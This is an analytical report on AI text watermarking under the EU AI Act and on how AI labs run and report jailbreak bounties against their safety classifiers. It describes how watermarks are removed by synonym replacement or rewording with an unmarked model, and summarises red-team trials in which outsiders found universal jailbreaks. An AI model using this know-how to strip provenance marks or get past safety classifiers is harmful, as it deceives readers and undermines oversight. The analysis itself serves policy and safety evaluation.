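According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* notes that this required ChatGPT to have written enough new text. It is unclear what the figure measures. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) interprets it as the share of ChatGPT's text that the tool catches, while Aaronson had spoken of 99.9% confidence in the verdict. Neither interpretation gives a false positive rate, which OpenAI has called low without publishing a number.

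If ChatGPT wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, a watermark detector that caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's essays and wrongly flagged one human essay in a thousand would flag nearly all of the 200 and, on average, fewer than one of the other 800. The classifier would have flagged 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the human ones. This comparison favors the watermark because it assumes that every student who cheated used ChatGPT and handed in long passages with few changes.

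OpenAI also had two surveys from April 2023. In the worldwide survey, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one. (This may be the 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries about disclosure and detection that OpenAI's case study mentions.) In the survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% expected to use the product less if it "deployed watermarks and a rival didn't", in the Journal's words as quoted by Willison.

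News sites that retold the story often dropped part of that condition. BGR's opening paragraphs say that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT, not just use it less, although a later passage gives the finding correctly. Infosecurity Magazine says that nearly a third would be "turned off". The survey question did not cover a market in which every company had a watermark.

The two surveys are compatible, because someone may want to know whether a machine wrote a news article or a student's essay and still prefer that nobody can tell when one wrote their own emails. The people who most want detection are often not the AI companies' customers. *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a 2026 analysis of watermarking, uses homework as one example of how readers want to know what they are looking at, while AI companies have little reason to produce evidence that their own tools were used.

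According to The Decoder, OpenAI last discussed the watermark in early June 2024 and decided to look into less controversial alternatives. It also wanted an internal plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, according to the documents, "we risk credibility as responsible actors". OpenAI therefore saw risks both in doing nothing and in releasing the tool.

### Testing OpenAI's reasons

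In an August 2024 blog update, OpenAI called its text watermark highly accurate, and the Journal reported that the company had found no loss of quality in ChatGPT's writing. But OpenAI said it was holding the watermark back because bad actors could easily remove it, it could stigmatise people who write in English as a second language, and its release would have effects beyond OpenAI.

The first of these is true, and EFF, a digital-rights group with no chatbot to sell, agrees. It expects some amount of rewording to defeat any watermark based on word choice, and points out that a weaker AI model without a watermark could do the rewording. It also warns that a public detector would let people edit a text until the mark disappeared. But OpenAI's researchers knew about these weaknesses in 2022, when they still hoped to release the tool, so circumvention alone does not explain why the project stalled.

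OpenAI also tolerated easy evasion in other tools. It began attaching provenance metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024, although its case study from that year said that even unsophisticated people could remove such metadata by taking a screenshot. In the August update, it called metadata a promising alternative for text too, although a retyped copy would not carry the metadata. OpenAI argued for metadata on the grounds that a cryptographic signature produces no false positives. If that was the deciding advantage, the company cared more about avoiding false accusations than about catching every cheat.

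False accusations are a serious reason for caution, and OpenAI had relevant experience from its classifier. The case study called it a key lesson that people may overlook a tool's limitations and draw wrong conclusions. A more accurate detector could even be worse for the few people it wrongly flags, since a teacher who has heard "99.9%" may not listen to them. Still, OpenAI had released a tool that wrongly flagged 9% of human texts. Its objection that a watermark would produce many false positives in total is convincing mainly if the company had become more cautious since then, which is possible.

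The concern for non-native writers is harder to assess. In its update, OpenAI attributes it to "our research" but gives no figures. The harm would also depend on who could use the detector and what schools did with the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* describes a wider worry that anyone who uses ChatGPT for everyday work could be criticized for it. Those people deserve fair treatment, and many are also OpenAI's customers, so concern for them and concern for sales would both lead OpenAI to withhold the detector.

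In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024), the spokesperson's only comment on effects beyond OpenAI is that the watermark would probably affect "the broader ecosystem". That phrase is too vague to test, but one such effect might be that teachers would treat an essay without ChatGPT's mark as honest work, even if another company's model had written it.

An insider's account supports the commercial explanation. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave in late 2025, Aaronson says that OpenAI never deployed his method because it was worried, "among other things", that customers would hate the watermark and leave for a competitor. Aaronson has a stake in the matter, since he invented the method and regrets that OpenAI didn't use it. But his account matches the survey, and his phrase "among other things" allows that the reasons OpenAI gave in public may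 also have mattered.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) also makes Willison's point about competitive disadvantage, describing the loss of users as a realistic risk for any company that moves first. When Anthropic adopted a watermark in 2026, the business press reported that users were cancelling their subscriptions in protest, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). However, Google had put a very similar watermark into its Gemini chatbot, so switching to a large competitor did not always mean avoiding watermarks. Google gave few people access to its detector, though, so a student using Gemini had little reason to fear that a teacher would detect it.

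The two tools differ most clearly in this commercial risk. The classifier judged text from any company's model, so it put ChatGPT at no particular disadvantage, while the watermark could expose only OpenAI's own users. A company worried about competitors would be expected to release the first and hold back the second, as OpenAI did. But the order of events gives another possible reason for withholding the watermark, since OpenAI had by then seen how the public used a detector.

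### What the documents leave open

The documents show that OpenAI had measured the commercial risk by April 2023, more than a year before it chose to look for alternatives. They do not show how much that risk influenced the decision. Survey answers about a hypothetical product are a poor guide to behaviour, and Infosecurity Magazine describes the respondents as loyal users, who may not resemble the customers most likely to leave. The public has seen only what the Journal selected from the documents, and whoever leaked them may well have wanted OpenAI to release the tool.

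The options OpenAI considered but did not adopt offer some further evidence about why it held the detector back. Staff discussed giving it to educators, or to companies that help schools identify AI-written work and plagiarism. A trial with a few universities could have measured the harm to non-native writers before many people had access, and would have made it harder for cheats to test their essays against the detector. It would have done much less to protect sales, because OpenAI would still have had to watermark the text of students in the trial, and those who objected could have switched to another chatbot.

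OpenAI ran no such trial in public, which suggests that commercial concerns played a real part in its decision. This isn't proof, because a cautious company might also have wanted to keep the detector from teachers, who are the people most likely to punish students over a false positive. OpenAI wanted both to keep customers and to avoid harming students, and no public evidence shows that it would have released the watermark if it had had only one of these concerns.

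## What happened when the law required AI text to be marked?

From 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act required providers of new systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. As Ball explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), an amending regulation gave providers until 2 December for systems already on the EU market, which included most of the chatbots people were using that summer.

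### What the European and Californian rules require

Article 50(2) requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", and companies may take cost and the state of the art into account. It doesn't name a technique, set an acceptable error rate or specify who must be able to detect the mark. The duty does not apply where a system only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

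A Code of Practice fills in some of these gaps. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026, with one section for companies that provide AI systems and another for those that use them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organisations signed. In return, the Commission promised them more legal certainty, since enforcement would focus on whether they kept to the Code. OpenAI announced its support the day after publication, in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026).

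Accounts of the Code's rules on detection differ. Search Engine Journal reports that companies must give people a way to verify their marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that, for text, companies need only give this access to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on the narrower reading.

California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. Companies may place reasonable limits on access to the tool, but only to address demonstrable risks to the system's security or integrity. The Act does not require a tool for text. European law requires companies to mark text, but neither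 law clearly entitles an ordinary reader to check an essay.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text, the watermark Google DeepMind developed for the Gemini chatbot, and applied it worldwide. It adds the mark at the model level, so the mark appears in text from Claude's apps, the developer interface (API) and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 3 December, the day after the deadline for older systems, Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for how varied the model's word choices are.

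OpenAI took a more limited approach. On 5 October it announced that textGrain would reach eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex "over the coming weeks". Elsewhere, text from both products would stay unmarked by default. API customers in any country could turn the watermark on for some models, but it would be off by default. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't name those models or say what makes a ChatGPT or Codex text eligible.

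textGrain differs from the method OpenAI shelved in 2024. In Scott Aaronson's scheme, the secret key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, which can make a model's answers to a repeated question too alike. textGrain only changes how likely each word is. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026) includes a simplified example from an interview with Li Xiang, the textGrain paper's first author. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but someone who knows the key can check whether a text favors the words that key made more likely. OpenAI limits how much the watermark may reduce the model's freedom to choose words. A higher limit makes the mark easier to detect and the answers less varied.

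Google had less to change because it had watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI, published its watermark on the day of the December deadline. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a method that selects each word by the same mathematical rule as Aaronson's, which OpenAI had left unused. It refines Aaronson's method by holding several sets of keys and picking one at random for each request, which keeps answers varied.

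Each company's watermark did well in that company's own comparison. OpenAI found its textGrain watermark at least as good as SynthID-Text, while Mistral found that its method beat both when all three reduced the variety of answers by the same amount. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked passages of 256 tokens at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's main results use a 1% target and different texts, so the two companies' detection rates aren't directly comparable.

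### Did they meet the December deadline?

Most of the evidence that the large companies met the deadline comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's is the most specific, because the company lists the models by name and acknowledges where the mark may fail. OpenAI's October timetable left eight weeks before the deadline, but it doesn't prove that the rollout finished on time. Mistral's research post explains how its watermark works, which is weaker evidence of compliance than a list of marked products would be.

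OpenAI's API is the hardest case to judge because a business that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model may itself be the "provider" that Article 50(2) binds. OpenAI said that making watermarking optional lets customers decide how it fits their own transparency obligations. Anthropic also tells developers to work out what the article requires of them, but its model's text is already watermarked. With OpenAI's default, a developer who overlooks the rule produces unmarked text.

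Outsiders can't easily check whether a lab has marked its text, because a watermark is invisible without the key. A customer in Paris could ask ChatGPT for a thousand essays and still not know whether OpenAI had marked them.

### Who can check a text

| Company | Where it marks text | Who can check text | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide, in supported models | Eligible organisations, and some businesses checking their own Claude output | Signed records in files made with Claude |
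| OpenAI | By default for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex; optional in the API | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Images and audio |
| Google | In Gemini, since 2024 | No public text checker | Images, video and audio |

Organisations eligible to use Anthropic's detector include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. They have to request access because the detector is still in what Anthropic calls a private preview, which the company plans to expand. A university could apply, but a student it accuses of using AI does not appear to qualify.

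OpenAI decides on applications case by case. Abu-Fadel suggests that a newsroom might qualify. An approved user learns only whether the detector found an OpenAI watermark, not who requested the text or what they asked for.

Public tools can check media other than text for AI marks. OpenAI's tool looks for both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark in a file. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because editing or uploading a file can remove them. Anthropic's free checker runs in the user's browser, but *Check if a file was made with Claude* says the checker does not cover text. When Search Engine Journal compared the companies' tools after Anthropic's announcement, none of them let the public verify text.

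On the day of the December deadline, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise…* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether text was AI-generated. Aaronson told Byrne he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

### How well OpenAI's watermark works

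OpenAI tested textGrain with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to write the same thing.

Editing reduced detection more than short length did. In a separate test on 400-token texts, the detector found 92% of the watermarks in unedited text. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

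The table uses the earlier example of a teacher who checks 100 essays, 20 of them AI-written. We assume that ChatGPT wrote all 20 and marked them as AI text, and that exactly 1% of the human essays trigger a false alarm. The last row gives the results for the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

| Test | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of passing essays that are AI-written |
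|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 400 tokens, unedited | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4% | 1% |
| textGrain, 200 tokens, unedited | 16.0 | 0.8 | 5% | 5% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, 10% synonyms | 13.2 | 0.8 | 6% | 8% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, 25% synonyms | 3.4 | 0.8 | 19% | 17% |
| 2023 classifier | 5.2 | 7.2 | 58% | 17% |

textGrain works far better than the classifier when a student copies and pastes AI text. But if the student replaces a quarter of the words, it catches fewer AI-written essays than the classifier did on its own test set. A teacher can then conclude almost nothing from an essay that passes, as with the classifier. The watermark's remaining advantage is that it rarely flags human writing.

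Real essays are often longer than 400 tokens, which would help the detector. The assumption that every cheat uses ChatGPT favours textGrain much more because, as Fan notes, one company's detector can't recognise another's output. Li told Fan that the watermark is mainly useful against people who copy AI text without changing it.

A teacher who wanted to cover four chatbots would therefore need four detectors. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human essays, and their errors were independent, about 4% of honest students would be flagged by at least one. In the class of 100, that is about three innocent students instead of one. False alarms increase with each company's watermark the teacher checks for, even if every detector works as promised.

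### Did the law change what the labs did?

The law led AI providers to add watermarks to products that had lacked them. Anthropic said that it and several other large providers were adopting watermarks to comply, and OpenAI gave the same reason for textGrain.

Comparing OpenAI before and after the Act gives weak evidence of the law's effect, because the technology also improved in that time and OpenAI might have released textGrain in 2026 without any law. Comparing places on the same day avoids that problem. textGrain works as well in Toronto as in Paris, but only users in Paris get it by default, which the law can explain and better technology can't.

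Google marked Gemini's text two years before the law required it, so a law isn't always necessary. But Google also had its own watermarking technology to promote, and few people could check Gemini's text for the mark.

OpenAI's reasons for staying cautious outside Europe are less clear. Its old worry about losing users to unmarked rivals should have weakened, because text from Gemini and Claude is watermarked everywhere, though some customers could still move to smaller companies' chatbots or run an open model themselves. The danger of false accusations is not a strong reason either, as long as OpenAI decides who may use the detector, because a watermark that almost nobody can check will lead to few accusations in any country.

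The most likely explanation for OpenAI's regional launch is that the company still saw drawbacks in a default watermark and accepted them only where the law required it. OpenAI said that a regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". This reason has some merit because a watermark stays in a text permanently, so a later decision to open the detector, or a leak of the key, could expose people who wrote with ChatGPT years earlier. But OpenAI could also learn from a trial outside Europe.

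Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same European law but made opposite decisions about marking text in the rest of the world. Anthropic marks text worldwide, which United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* treats as the company's choice because European law does not require it. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to confine the mark to Europe. OpenAI limits marking by region in its own apps and leaves API customers to decide for themselves, but a watermark built into every use of a model may be harder to confine.

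OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their text detectors, which neither law clearly requires them to make public. OpenAI does offer a free public checker for images and audio, as California requires, and added audio on 31 July, two days before the law there became operative. The law is probably not the whole reason for the difference. OpenAI opened its image checker in May, well before it had to, and a signed record in a file supports a much firmer conclusion than a statistical pattern in a few hundred words.

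### The case for closed detectors, and the reply

Restricting access to a detector protects innocent people from careless users. At a 1% false positive rate, a public website that received a million human-written texts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Many of the people running those checks would not know the writer and would have no duty to hear the writer's side. OpenAI had already faced this problem on a smaller scale with its 2023 classifier, when it feared that people were relying on the tool despite its warnings.

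Correctly detecting a watermark can still lead to a false accusation that AI wrote the text. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Claude may mark text it only proofread, although the Act exempts such help. Meanwhile, a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports that translation and formatting may also leave a mark.

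Translation could lead a detector to flag honest students. Suppose 10 of the 80 honest students in the example wrote their essays in another language and had ChatGPT translate them, with the teacher's permission. If the detector caught 95% of the translations too, it would flag about 29 essays. About 10 of them, or a third, would belong to students who had done nothing wrong. Proofreading should cause fewer of these flags, because a model that copies most of a person's sentences has few word choices it can use to leave a mark.

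Mike Masnick argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Techdirt, 2026) that the burden of watermarking falls on people who use AI tools properly. A public detector would add to that burden by letting any employer or acquaintance check for the mark.

The second argument for restriction, made by EFF, is that cheats could test their edits against a public detector. A student who replaces a tenth of the words in a 400-token passage still has about a two-in-three chance of being detected, and can't tell whether the edits have worked without such a detector. Li told Fan that unrestricted access would amount to giving people a tool for removing the watermark. Researchers are still studying whether a detector can be both public and hard to exploit, a question that *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) takes up.

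However, a mark informs only the people who can read it. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The description fits text better than images, which the public can often check. A detector that only a research institute may operate does not help a reader who wonders whether a chatbot wrote a product review.

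Restricting access to detectors also prevents less evasion than claimed. A student can evade detection without a detector by replacing a quarter of the words or having a model that doesn't mark its text rewrite the essay. Restriction also doesn't keep the tool from everyone who might misuse it. Anthropic accepts applications from educational organisations, whose staff can punish students, and refusing access to the general public doesn't make those staff read results carefully.

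Restricted access is a further problem when the company that made the model also chooses who may examine the detector. Google has released SynthID's text watermarking as open source, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. With that code, outside researchers can watermark text from another model and measure the errors. But only someone with access to OpenAI's own detector can find out how strongly ChatGPT's live output is marked, or how often the detector flags real students' work. OpenAI could therefore refuse access to the people most likely to embarrass it.

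The risks justify some limits on use, but they are a weaker reason to let each company choose who uses its detector. Li thinks any wider access would need rules on who may use the detector, how often they may query it and how they should interpret the results. An outside body could apply such rules to every company's detector. It could refuse very short texts, log searches to catch people who resubmit the same essay, and let an accused student request a check on the same terms as a teacher.

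## Do jailbreak bounties find weaknesses or advertise strength?

A lab that pays outsiders to break its safeguards also decides who may try, what they must achieve and what they may disclose afterwards. These rules affect how likely anyone is to succeed. The lab benefits either way, because it can repair any flaw that participants find or, if they find none, cite that result at its next launch.

AI labs were slow to pay for jailbreaks. When OpenAI opened a bounty for security flaws in 2023, it left out the behaviour of its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's reason, which was that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech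 company yet had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. (By its own account, Anthropic had already been running an invitation-only programme for its released models.)

### How the rules shape the result

An invitation-only bounty lets a lab keep dangerous material among people it has vetted. Anthropic (2025) said it restricted one round so that it could answer submissions quickly. But restricting entry limits the number of attempts and may leave out the kind of person who would attack the model without permission.

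The definition of success matters just as much. Suppose a jailbreak works on each forbidden question four times in five, independently of the others. It would work on all five questions in a five-question test 33% of the time, but on all ten in a ten-question test only 11% of the time. A lab that requires success on more questions will see fewer winners, even if its safeguards are no stronger.

A short contest gives attackers less time to learn how the safeguards behave, and a small reward attracts fewer experts. The lab also chooses whether people attack a prototype, the finished product or a different model with similar safeguards, and a good result for one may not apply to the others. The publication terms determine whether anyone outside the contest can check the lab's claims about it.

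### Anthropic's two trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials in which outsiders tried to get past the classifiers.

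| | First trial | Public trial, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 183 people, by invitation | 339 people, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Highest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

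The first trial tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic then built a version that refused fewer harmless requests and needed less computing power, and apparently used it for the public trial.

No team got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days of the public trial, but four did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic decided that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case, because the team had to change its method for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two did not meet the definition. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four teams $55,000.

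If the trial had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody had cleared it. The company announced cash prizes only on the third day. The money may have attracted stronger attackers or kept them working, though the timing alone can't show that.

Two features of the public trial helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would try to repair a live product as soon as it noticed an attack. The grader made some mistakes, and Anthropic calculated that running it again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

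Anthropic's count of 339 participants may leave out people who tried the first question and failed, because its chart shows the same number of users passing that question.

### What zero successes prove

The two results look contradictory, but they aren't. Suppose each entrant has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that all 183 fail is

(1 − p)^183.

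This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1.6%, so the first trial gave good evidence against a success rate of 5% or 10% per person but could not rule out 1%.

In the public trial, one of 339 entrants succeeded. At that rate, a group of 183 would find nothing 58% of the time. The result is similar if we count hours instead of people. If attackers need 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a 3,000-hour trial will miss it about 44% of the time.

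A success rate of 0.3% is low for a contest but high for a product with millions of users. If a thousand people with the contestants' skill and patience attacked the system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95%.

Entrants differ in skill, and a few experts probably account for most of the danger, so the number of experts who join may matter more than the total number of entrants. Because the system, questions and entrants also changed between the trials, the results can't show whether the safeguards became weaker.

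The rewards were small for the effort. If one entrant had won the full $15,000 in the first trial, the average pay across all entrants' work would have been about $5 an hour. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid in the public trial comes to about $15 an hour. Many entrants probably took part out of curiosity or for the reputation. A criminal group or a government that expected a large gain could spend far more time on the problem than the entrants did.

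### How Anthropic announced the results

Anthropic began its post of 3 February 2025 by reporting that the prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, and acknowledged in the same sentence its high refusal rate and heavy computing requirements. These made the prototype impractical. Anthropic then described an updated version that was practical and had done about as well in automated tests, but the public had not yet tested it.

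The automated tests also show that individual jailbreak prompts can work even if no universal jailbreak is found. Anthropic tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on the updated version, and about 440 of them (4.4%) worked, compared with 86% on a model without the classifiers.

News of the break came out in stages. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic posted that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Four days later, Anthropic updated its original post to report a universal jailbreak, the number of hours, the prizes and the grader's errors. It named the winners the following week. HackerOne, which ran the contest with Anthropic, also listed all four winning teams in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, but presented the result mainly as a success for this kind of testing.

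Anthropic publicised a bad result here, along with most of the figures outsiders need to judge it. This counts against the prediction that labs will leave such figures out. But Anthropic could not easily have stayed silent, because it had promised at the start of the trial to announce any successful jailbreaks, and the four winning teams would have known if it broke that promise. Making the promise before anyone knew the outcome was probably the most useful part of the trial's design.

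Anthropic later gave a shorter account of the bounty. In a 2026 post about the next version of the classifiers, it wrote that the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks and that bounty participants had found one. It did not mention the other three teams that had obtained all eight answers.

The same post reports more than 1,700 hours of testing on the new version, with 198,000 attempts, one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculates this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate it had measured. Dividing by queries makes almost any system look strong, because attackers try many small variations of an idea. The universal jailbreak in the public trial amounts to about 0.003 per thousand chats, yet that system had failed within a week. Reporting the newer result as one vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours is more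 informative.

Anthropic has not reported every round in the same way. In May 2025 it offered researchers up to $25,000 to attack an unreleased version of the classifiers. When the round closed, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, but its closing notice did not include the number of entrants or successes.

### When a bounty result becomes a defence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a bounty the company ran with Gray Swan, an AI security firm. Invited testers attacked Fable, while the public attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. According to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, it produced two jailbreaks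 that worked only on particular tasks and no universal one.

By the earlier arithmetic, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a rate of about one every 330 hours. SecurityWeek accurately reported at launch that an external bounty of over 1,000 hours had "yielded no universal jailbreaks", but did not convey how weak a guarantee that is. In the same system card, Anthropic reported a less favorable finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The institute warned against using those times to measure the strength of the safeguards.

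Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the order was mistaken, citing, among other reasons, thousands of hours of testing and the absence of any universal jailbreak.

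Anthropic had a reasonable case. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. But a bounty for universal jailbreaks could not have ruled out narrower ones, and a narrow one was enough to alarm the government. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would turn up.

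The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The suspension gives labs a stronger reason to find jailbreaks before outsiders do, but also to control what outsiders may say about them.

Anthropic also decides which reports count. It now distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock probably harmless requests, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. In June it classified every Fable jailbreak reported by then as minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after its launch, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had to weigh the hacker's claim against the company's.

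0DIN, an outside firm that keeps its own catalogue of jailbreaks, tried them on successive Anthropic models. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut short the testing of Fable. These figures support Anthropic's claim that its safeguards have improved. They also show that a model with no known universal jailbreak can still have several that work on some requests. The counts don't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do.

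Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have drafted a 0-to-4 scale to make the severity of jailbreaks easier to compare. It covers what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone can discover it or turn it into an attack. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since a secret technique threatens fewer people, but it also lets a lab lower a flaw's score by persuading the finder to keep quiet. A reader would therefore need the other three scores to judge the safeguards.

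### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information. It accepts applications and invites people it already trusts, but it has never opened these rounds to everyone.

| Round | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | Ten questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
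| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five questions, without setting off moderation, in the Codex desktop app only | $25,000 |
| Continuing programme, from July 2026 | OpenAI's own biosafety challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI dropped that prize for GPT-5.5, though it could still pay smaller amounts for partial success. It also cut the test to five questions, which should have made the bounty easier to win if the questions were about as hard as before. A company that mainly wanted to report zero successes would have had little reason to shorten the test.

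In each of the first three rounds, the non-disclosure agreement covered findings as well as prompts. OpenAI still requires participants in the continuing programme to sign one, but its July announcement doesn't specify what the agreement covers.

OpenAI gave no results from earlier rounds when it announced later ones. It didn't say how many people had entered, how many hours they had spent or how many had won, and it didn't claim that the safeguards had held. The doubled reward doesn't show how the earlier rounds went either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, because somebody had and the company wanted more reports, or because it needed to attract better testers.

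OpenAI's other bounty programmes pay different amounts. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, such as an attacker taking control of a user's AI agent, but left jailbreaks to the private rounds. The journalist Tom Quinn put its top reward at $7,500. OpenAI pays much more for ordinary security flaws. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) describes an increase that November. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus.

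A universal biology jailbreak earns more than the basic reward for most critical security flaws, but less than a third of the highest payment. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about biological misuse. Engineers can often fix a coding error completely, while a jailbreak may point to a weakness that returns in another form, as OpenAI argued in 2023. A flaw that exposes customers' data also has an obvious cost for the company. But experts who can do both kinds of work will notice the difference, and the jailbreak reward will affect how many of them apply.

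Contests that cover several labs offer another source of money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading companies. Such a contest could test competing products under the same rules, which no lab's own bounty does. But Gray Swan also runs a bounty with Anthropic, so it has a commercial relationship with at least one company whose safeguards people test on its platform.

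### What a lab should keep secret

A working jailbreak prompt should stay secret even after the lab has fixed its own model, because it may also work on another company's model, whose engineers have had no warning. Even a vague description of the prompt may save an attacker weeks. A lab may also have good reason to delay announcing that someone has succeeded, because attackers would then know that a search is worth their time while the flaw is still unfixed.

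These arguments apply much less to the number of entrants, hours and successes, or to the time before the first break, once the lab has repaired the flaw. Anthropic published all of those figures for its 2025 public trial without printing a working prompt. The time to the first break may be especially useful. Anthropic said it wanted Fable's classifiers to hold "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and readers can't judge whether a lab has met such an aim without knowing how long its safeguards lasted.

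The figures could mislead people, as a lab might object. A company whose contest was hard to win and drew few entrants would look safer than one that invited hundreds of experts and set an easier test. Labs that published honest numbers might also start running contests that were less likely to expose weaknesses. But publishing the rules with the results would let readers allow for these differences. If a lab publishes neither, readers have only its general assurance.

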